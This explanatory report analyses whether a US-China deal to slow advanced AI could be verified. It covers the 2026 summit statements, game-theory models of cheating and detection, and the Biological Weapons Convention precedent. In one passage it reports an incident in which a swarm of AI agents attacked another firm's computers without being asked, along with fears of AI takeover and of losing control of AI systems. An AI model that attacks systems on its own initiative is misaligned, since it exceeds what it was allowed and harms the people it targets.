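# Verification and the choice between restraint and racing in advanced AI

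## What an AI restraint deal would limit and why checking it matters

An AI restraint deal is an agreement between rival states to limit, slow or declare some part of their AI development. No such deal exists as of early December 2026. The idea mostly concerns the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. It borrows from Cold War arms control, in that each side gives up some freedom to build on condition that the other does too. The alternative is a race in which each state tries to reach the most powerful systems first and relies on its lead for safety.

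People who want a deal usually argue that safety work needs more time than a race allows. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend). People who prefer to race see the lead itself as the protection. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

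### Compute, training runs and data centers

Most proposals for a deal start from compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. Unlike ideas, chips can in principle be counted, because they are physical, expensive and come in fairly few kinds.

A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. Software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, over and over, until its outputs score well. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of operations:

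$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is each chip's top speed in operations per second, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach, and $t$ is the time in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips with a top speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, would perform about $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Half as many chips running for twice as long would perform the same number. So an outsider who knows how many chips a site holds can work out the largest run possible there in a given period, but not what the chips actually did.

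A data center is the building or campus that houses the chips and their power supply and cooling. The biggest ones draw as much electricity as a city. The same data center can be used to train a new model one month and to run a finished model for customers the next, which complicates a deal that restricts training but not the use of finished models.

### What a deal could restrict

The simplest restraint deal would cap the number of computing operations either party could use in a training run. Such a cap is easy to write into a treaty, but it is only a proxy for what the finished model can do, which is what people worry about. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year unless the parties kept lowering it.

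A rule requiring advance declaration is less demanding. Before starting a large run, a state must tell the other side where it will happen and roughly how big it will be, but the run itself stays legal. A state would cheat by carrying out a run without declaring it, so the checker has to establish that the list of declared runs is complete, which is much harder than confirming that the runs on the list match their descriptions.

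A deal could also limit automated AI research. AI systems already do part of the work of designing and building their successors. The worry is that each generation will speed up the next until people lose track of what they are building, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Amodei's sequel to his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes speed limits on this loop among five principles for legislation. A treaty could apply the same idea between states, but this would probably be the hardest limit to check from outside, because an AI agent designing an experiment and one booking a flight can run on identical chips in the same building.

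Finally, the parties could agree on warning signs in advance and both pause if one appeared in either country. Amodei's September essay discusses an incident that might count as such a sign, in which a swarm of agents belonging to OpenAI, a rival US company, attacked the computers of another firm, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. Under a pause agreement, each side would have to find out that a sign had appeared, typically inside a laboratory whose owners would rather keep quiet about it, and then check that the other side had stopped.

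All of these restrict development. States can also make promises about use, such as not building biological weapons with AI. These promises leave both sides free to train whatever they like.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a cap on training runs is in force and satellite photographs show that a data center has doubled its power supply. Collecting the photographs is monitoring. Analysts must decide whether the site is preparing a run above the cap or serving more customers. That judgment is verification, and it more often yields a probability than proof. Enforcement is what the other government does in response. It might complain in private, cut off chip exports, or leave the deal and race. No higher authority can make two nuclear powers comply, so each must enforce the deal itself.

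An agreement and the monitoring to check it can each exist without the other. Two states might watch each other closely with no agreement to judge compliance against, which is roughly the present situation. They might also sign a detailed agreement with no way to monitor compliance.

The choice between restraint and racing depends on whether a deal is still better than racing when neither side can tell if the other is complying. A state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on could end up worse off than if both had raced. Both governments may therefore refuse to sign, even if each would like both sides to slow down. Some people conclude that an unverifiable deal is worthless, while others think that partial verification, combined with ordinary intelligence work, would be enough to deter cheating. A government that sees its own AI systems as the main danger has reason to be careful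 with them whatever its rival does, so verification hardly matters for that kind of restraint.

### Letters, summits and statements in 2026

None of the commitments that the US and Chinese governments announced to each other in 2026 provides for verification between states, and most set no limit that could be verified.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the United States and China had agreed at a May summit in Beijing to launch new talks on AI safety. Former officials who spoke to him valued such talks partly as monitoring, because they expected them to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

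On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei took up the phrase in his September 12 essay. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to learn much from. He changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building the next AI and because of the Hugging Face attack. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so.

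His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Evaluators can verify the first step because they work inside the company, but rival governments have no such people inside each other's laboratories.

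Both governments responded on September 14. President Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes both remarks, neither of which was about verification. The objections it reports were more basic. Many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead, as US limits on chip exports are already meant to do. Amodei's position gives that reading some support, because he opposes selling advanced chips to China and in November rejected a general pause, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Paul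 Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that an agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries had not settled the role of government, which models to test, or how to test them. It's hard to design checks before agreeing on what to check, so verification was at most one obstacle among several that month.

The leaders met in Washington later in September. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks shortly before the visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit made that dialogue regular and added a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly the same. The American text provides for an exchange of views on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's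 term for AI), with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses the term AI and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

The incident channel is the closest these texts come to describing a flow of information about a rival's AI work, and it depends entirely on self-reporting. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If no message comes, the receiving government can't know whether there was no incident or the other side chose not to report one. A few days later, Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Xinhua, 2026).

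On September 29 Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads or senior executives of six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. This one does contain checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
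- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The auditors report to the company's own board, and foreign governments learn nothing from them. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the same time, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

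The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit. In public, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This promise concerns how AI is used, and it extends one that Xi and President Biden made in Lima in 2024, that humans and not AI would decide on any use of nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

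The scope of the new promise is unclear. In one interview quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" military operations, which are very different commitments. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent described no means of checking it. Competition continued, and in the same week as the summit the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centers.

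Trump went further than Bessent on November 20. He told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media. In the quoted remarks, he did not name any specific rule or say how compliance would be checked.

As of November 17, the November round of the dialogue was still to come, and officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No public report in English or Chinese has since confirmed a separate session. The governments may be counting the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue.

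The agenda Bessent set out on November 10 does not include verification. He expected the US and China to share model-testing methods and set up direct alerts for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the unresolved issues.

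## How the chance of catching a cheater changes the choice

A government deciding whether to sign a restraint deal has to weigh what it gains if both sides keep the deal against what it loses if its rival cheats. A rival that has signed has to weigh the rewards of cheating against the consequences of being caught. Both decisions depend on the chance of detection. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a rough way to work out how high that chance has to be.

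### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose each of two states can either hold back or race. That makes four possible outcomes, and a lot depends on how each state ranks them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compared two games whose rankings differ only at the top:

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | 1st | 2nd |
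| Both hold back | 2nd | 1st |
| Both race | 3rd | 3rd |
| It holds back while its rival races | 4th | 4th |

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if everyone cooperates. A hunter who chases a rabbit instead gets a meal he likes less, and the others get nothing. No hunter wants to cheat partners who are cooperating, but he will chase the rabbit if he doubts that they will cooperate. Jervis pointed out that a state can have this doubt even about a rival with good intentions, because the rival may misunderstand the situation or may itself doubt a third party.

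In a stag hunt, then, monitoring only has to reassure each side that the other is still cooperating, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has to deter cheating, so getting caught must lead to consequences the cheater would dislike.

A government is in a prisoner's dilemma if it believes that a secret lead in AI would be decisive and that it could control whatever it built. President Trump's September remark that whoever wins AI wins fits this belief. A government is in a stag hunt if it believes that a system built in a hurry might escape everyone's control, so that even an unopposed lead would be worse than shared restraint. Some company heads talk this way. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." According to *Racing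 to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when one game turns into the other. In its model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from losing control would far outweigh the value of a safe win, both states pause out of self-interest. If the harm would be small by comparison, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the game can be a stag hunt or a lopsided case in which the frontrunner pauses out of fear while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier to sustain, as does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.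 The model leaves out verification, but it suggests that in the lopsided case inspectors would mainly need to watch the laggard's data centers, because the frontrunner would hold back even without a deal.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the superintelligence race as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and concludes that rational states would probably not need strong enforcement, only enough verification to support trust. But a government can't observe how its rival ranks the outcomes. Jervis advised any state that wants cooperation to understate what it would gain by exploiting the other side, and a state planning to cheat has even more reason to do so. It therefore seems prudent to ask what would deter a rival that does want to cheat.

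### The would-be cheater

Consider a state that has signed a deal and is thinking about a secret training run. Set the value of keeping the deal at zero. If the other side doesn't find out in time, the cheater gains $G$. If the other side does find out in time, the cheater loses $L$. Write $d$ for the chance of discovery in time. Cheating is then worth $(1-d)G - dL$ on average, and complying pays when this is zero or less:

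$$d \ge \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If $L = 5$ in arbitrary units (all numbers here are illustrative), a detection chance of about 29% is enough to deter a secret run that would bring a gain of 2. A gain of 10 requires about 67%, and a gain of 100 requires about 95%. Modest monitoring can therefore protect a deal about small advantages, but a deal about a decisive advantage needs monitoring that almost never fails.

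A heavier penalty can partly make up for weak detection. With $G = 100$, raising $L$ from 5 to 50 brings the required chance of detection back down to 67%. But it isn't obvious where such a penalty would come from. The mildest penalty is for the other side to start racing again. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a harsher one, in which states would disable a rival's threatening AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage. This threat may weaken because frontier projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that deterrence would then rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Better technology for checking compliance doesn't provide a penalty by itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes chips that can prove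 what their users are doing, acknowledges that a verification-only version would generally rely on some punishment outside the chip.

Another option is to reduce the gain from each act of cheating. Jervis recommended splitting a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that neither side gains much from a single defection. Suppose a deal is split into ten stages, and cheating on one stage gains 1 instead of 10, while a cheater who is caught still loses 5. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 67% to 17%. This only works if no single stage is long enough for one side to gain a decisive lead, which may be hard to arrange in AI.

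*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers as a fuller game, with costly monitoring and secret advances. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it successfully breaks the pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Compared with keeping the deal, a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side responds in time, so the formula above gives a break-even chance of $0.7/2.2$, or about 32%.

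Once detection passes that level, cheating on a compliant rival is worth less on average than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The countries may still end up racing, because each prefers restraint only if it expects the other to show it too. Gan finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone) even when monitoring is good enough to support a deal.

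### The would-be signer

A deal that deters a typical cheater might still be too dangerous to sign. Consider a government choosing between signing and racing, and set the value of racing at zero. Mutual restraint is worth $V$. With probability $q$ the rival cheats. If the government doesn't find out in time, it suffers a harm $H$, the damage from being surprised by a rival's lead. If it does find out in time, it still pays a smaller cost $c$, perhaps a few lost months and the expense of restarting its own program. Signing pays when

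$$(1-q)V \ge q\,[(1-d)H + dc]$$

The left side is the expected benefit from a rival that complies, and the right side is the expected damage from one that doesn't. Solving for $d$ gives the detection chance the government needs:

$$d \ge \frac{H - V(1-q)/q}{H - c}$$

Suppose $V = 10$, $q = 0.3$ and $c = 2$. If a surprise would do harm of 40, signing is worthwhile for the government only if the chance of detection is at least about 44%. If the harm would be 400, that minimum rises to about 95%. If the harm would be below roughly 23, signing is worthwhile even with no chance of detection, because the likely benefits outweigh the risk of being fooled.

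The disagreement about AI is largely about $H$, and it has a Cold War precedent. Jervis recalls the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had a large enough safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two sides could have agreed about the odds of spotting a Soviet program and still disagreed about whether to wait.

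So far $q$ has stayed fixed, but better detection also makes the rival less likely to cheat. Suppose the penalty is still 5, but the government doesn't know how much its rival would gain from a secret run and thinks gains of 2, 10 and 100 are equally likely. At a detection chance of 50%, a rival with a gain of 10 or 100 would cheat, so $q$ is two thirds. At 70%, only a rival with a gain of 100 would cheat, so $q$ is one third. With $V = 10$, $H = 40$ and $c = 2$, signing is worth about −10.7 at 50% and about +2.2 at 70%. If $q$ had stayed at two thirds, signing would still have been worth only about −5.6 at 70%, so most of the improvement comes from the rival being less likely to cheat.

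This effect depends on what the rival believes. A state that overrates its ability to hide will cheat when it shouldn't, and keeping the best monitoring methods secret makes them less of a deterrent. It is also unclear what value of $d$ a government should use today. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), hiding a site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult, but nobody can rule it out with full confidence.

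### Detection has to come in time

In both formulas, $d$ is the chance of timely detection, meaning that others discover the violation early enough to respond before the violator benefits. The chance of discovering it eventually can be much higher, so using that chance as $d$ can be misleading.

Gan's model shows the gap clearly. A follower starts six months behind the leader, but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The reason is that most of its progress comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Those 12 months are the leader's window for discovering a secret advance and restarting. If evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of $m$ findings per month, the chance of at least one finding within a window of $w$ months is

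$$d = 1 - e^{-mw}$$

In the main example, deterrence requires $m$ of about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Inspectors working at that rate would eventually catch any cheater who kept going, but they would have only a 32% chance of doing so within 12 months. That is just enough to make cheating unattractive at Gan's payoffs, but a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Holding a breakout's chance of success to 10% would require about six times as much monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, neither country would accept that much, even without counting the secrets that inspections can expose.

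The time the leader needs to respond also reduces the time it has to detect cheating. If it needed two months to restart, it would have ten months left, and the same monitoring would have about a 27% chance of catching a cheater instead of 32%.

The window is shorter when rivals are closely matched. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research would close the six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two countries are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so a deal can hold only if a small lead isn't decisive. In Gan's main example, a breakout would have to open a lead of at least 6.9 months before it mattered. These figures apply to the start of a pause, and the window gets shorter as both sides accumulate chips.

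### When the technology endangers its builder

A secret AI project might also harm the state that runs it. Cheating on a missile limit is very different, because the extra missiles mostly threaten the other side.

Suppose a government's secret run would bring a prize of 100 if it worked, but carries a 15% chance of losing control of the system, the risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing. If the harm to the government from losing control is 100, the average gain from an undetected run is $0.85 \times 100 - 0.15 \times 100 = 70$. With a penalty of 5 for discovery, the chance of detection must be about 93% to deter the run. If the harm is 500, the average gain falls to 10 and the required chance to 67%. If the harm is above about 567, a rational government wouldn't start the run even if it were certain to go undetected.

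So how well a deal must detect cheating depends on both how decisive a secret lead would be and how dangerous the technology is to whoever builds it. Fudenberg and Koh derived a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), using a model of two competing firms that they think might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm sees what the other has built only after a fixed delay, so a firm that starts racing can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

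The delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. When danger is low, no delay is short enough to keep both firms at a safe pace, because racing pays better. When danger is moderate, a safe pace can hold if the delay stays below a certain limit. When danger is high, it can hold however long the delay is. The moderate range runs from $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to $(1-g)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, $\beta$ is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and $g$ is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed.

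With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, that is a hazard rate between 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is constant whenever development is ahead of safety, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. A 50% increase in the hazard therefore makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. As in Gan's model, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, whatever the delay.

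But danger can also weaken a deal, because it makes retaliation riskier. The threat to restart deters cheating only if the other side believes it. In Gan's main example the threat is credible, since racing (1.0) beats waiting while the rival advances (0.6). Gan then tried the much higher risks of the scenario the model is based on, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level, a leader who discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than race, so the threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a cheater. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race more survivable.

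Jervis described the general problem as a shift to the game of Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides and each tries to make the other back down. Whether danger helps or hurts restraint therefore depends partly on how much of the risk a lone cheater faces. Danger reduces the temptation to cheat if a lone cheater already runs most of the risk, but it mainly discourages the victim from responding if most of the risk appears when a second country joins the race.

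*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the larger the prize must be to justify a first strike. In the paper's model of the AI race, the leader dominates the follower completely if it keeps control of its system, and both are ruined if it loses control. A state that expects its rival to build the system anyway therefore gains little protection by staying out.

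This seems right for a race without a deal, and for a government that puts $q$ close to 1. It is weaker when both sides are keeping a deal. A state that decides not to cheat then does avoid the danger, because nobody else is creating it. The argument is really about how hard it is to get from a race to a deal that both sides keep.

### Learning that a rival has stopped

Monitoring can also carry good news. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that race until they choose to stop for good, where each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. Stopping first is costly, because the rival keeps improving, and keeps adding to the danger, until the news reaches it. If news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster, although they would stop if they could see each other perfectly. In their simplest case, the minimum speed of news is

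$$\bar{\omega} = \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda - \alpha + \beta}$$

Here $r$ measures impatience, $\lambda$ is the hazard of disaster while anyone is still racing, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ mean the same as before. As in the deployment-delay model, the firms need more monitoring when the gains from progress are larger and less when the danger is greater. With $r = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$, the minimum monitoring rate is 1/15, so news of cheating must take no more than 15 time units to arrive on average.

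Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. If news travels below the minimum speed, no amount of trust makes it worthwhile to stop first. Over some range of speeds, faster monitoring can make things worse. If both firms plan to stop on the same day, quick news gives each a reason to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. At one fairly low level of trust, the plan to stop together fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3 time units, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. This gives governments a reason to settle the order of steps in a pause, because better monitoring alone might encourage both sides to wait.

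### What the calculation leaves out

This analysis treats a state as one person with one set of preferences. In practice, a laboratory or a ministry might run a secret project that the head of government doesn't want. The laboratory would get much of $G$ while the country bore most of $L$, so a detection chance high enough to deter the government might not deter the people doing the work. Domestic politics can also block a deal that passes both tests, or bring to power a leader who ranks the outcomes differently.

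The formulas also cover only two countries. If a third keeps developing AI, mutual restraint is worth less to each of the first two, so $V$ falls and both need better detection before they will sign. Jervis noted that a state's security needs grow with the number of enemies it must be ready to fight at once, so a government that fears several AI rivals may find no two-country deal safe enough. The formulas also assume that cheating is either detected or not, but real governments get ambiguous signs and false alarms.

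Finally, governments can be wrong about their own payoffs. Suppose that in the secret run with a prize of 100, the builder would lose 600 if it lost control. If the true risk of that is 15%, the builder loses 5 on average, and no outside deterrent is needed. But if the government's advisers put the risk at 2%, the government expects to gain 86, and deterring it takes a detection chance of about 95%. The rival has to base its plans on the advisers' estimate, which it probably can't see.

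## The argument that unverifiable agreements are worthless

Opponents of an AI restraint deal often have nothing against restraint itself. They object to relying on a rival's word. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A secret lead in AI could be decisive.
2. AI work is easy to hide.
3. A rival would therefore sign a deal and cheat.
4. The side that kept the deal would lose its lead, and would also watch its rival less closely because it trusted the deal.
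5. So a deal that nobody can check is worse than no deal.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. People who make this argument usually set the harm in the would-be signer's formula so high that even a modest chance of cheating rules out a deal.

### Who makes the argument

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that any government that took AI seriously enough to worry about its safety would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good.

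He compared AI with two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cuts that left each with thousands of nuclear warheads, so neither could gain much from a crash program to build more. Cuts to very low levels, or cuts made while technology is changing fast, are much less stable, because one cheater can overtake everyone else. He put AI in the second group and warned that a treaty-breaker could gain "a huge edge by secretly starting a crash program".

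He also worries that a rival could break the deal openly and, if a few months' lead is enough, win before the other side had restarted. Inspectors would do little to prevent this.

Aschenbrenner wanted an alliance of democracies to build a large lead and use some of it for safety. If the United States delayed six months, it would still be about 18 months ahead of a rival that never slowed if it had started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if it had started with a two-month lead. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

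Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, recommends a similar order. It says that the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models, and that the prospects for safety talks with China are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". But the paper makes no argument about verification, and it rejects the idea that the race has a finish line after which one side has won. It therefore supports the view that a lead matters a lot, but not the stronger claim that a secret lead would decide the outcome.

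American officials tend to state parts of the argument. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. According to a Greek news report, Enikos' *Politico* (2026), President Trump rejected limits on AI development in a September 2026 statement at the United Nations because he considers the technology crucial to American supremacy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among US policymakers and think tanks that the winner will be whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

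Congress is divided. In the same month, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause.

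### Advocates of slowing down accept much of it

People who want a slowdown often agree that an unverified one would be dangerous. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark thought more time would probably be good. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too "in a verifiable manner".

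Favaro and Clark's reasons overlap heavily with Aschenbrenner's. They wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that the chips and data used in them have many ordinary uses. Whoever carried on in secret while others paused might take the lead. Earlier arms treaties show that verification is possible, but governments took decades to build the equipment and the trust, and they didn't think there would be that much time with AI. They concluded that people should start building ways to verify agreements now, whereas Aschenbrenner concluded that the US should get further ahead.

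Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances. Verification is central to the deal because the parties don't trust each other. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how owners used them. The deal would also ban research that made compliance harder to check, presumably including ways to train powerful models on hardware that nobody tracks.

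In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argued for a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She held that restraint makes sense for each side only if that side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That confidence could fall well short of certainty, so her condition is easier to meet than a demand for proof.

Amodei's September essay allows for some slowing without any deal with China. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but no more. He agreed with Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger".

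### The claim that only open societies leak

Some people add that an unverified deal would bind only the United States. Employees, journalists, courts or members of Congress would probably expose a large American violation, while China has far fewer ways for one to come out. The Chinese government could therefore see that the United States was complying even without formal verification, but the US government would have to guess about China.

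This argument has some merit. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Espionage could widen the gap in what each country knows about the other. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key methods, some of which a person could explain in a one-hour call. China would then know whether the US was complying and would also get much of the American research.

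But open societies can keep large secrets. As Aschenbrenner points out, Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He expected the US government to move its leading AI researchers into a similarly secure project. If it did, outsiders would find it harder to see whether the US was complying, and China would have less reason to trust an unverified promise.

Secrets also get out of closed societies, usually through defectors and spies, but often too late to help. Openness reassures a rival only if the rival believes what it sees. Both problems arose with the treaty that critics of unverified deals cite most often.

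### A test case: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but provides for no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

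The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which did much of the secret work while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical business. At its peak the whole program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

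Western governments had suspicions but didn't grasp the size of the program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued in breach of the convention and ordered it to stop.

This is strong evidence for premise 3, that a rival will cheat if it expects to get away with it. The treaty doesn't even seem to have slowed the Soviet program. The case also shows that cheating can take years to discover. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the treaty took effect, whereas the leader in Gan's main example had 12 months to catch a secret AI project.

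The evidence for premise 2, that AI work is easy to hide, is less direct. Equipment for making vaccines can also make biological weapons, and it fits into ordinary buildings. AI chips also have innocent uses, but a frontier data center needs far more electricity than a biological laboratory.

The United States kept to the agreement, and had already turned part of its main weapons laboratory over to cancer research. This apparently did little to reassure Soviet scientists. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the US in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If the same happened with AI, American openness might not be enough to stop China from cheating out of fear. Inspections can therefore also help an honest government by letting it prove that it is complying.

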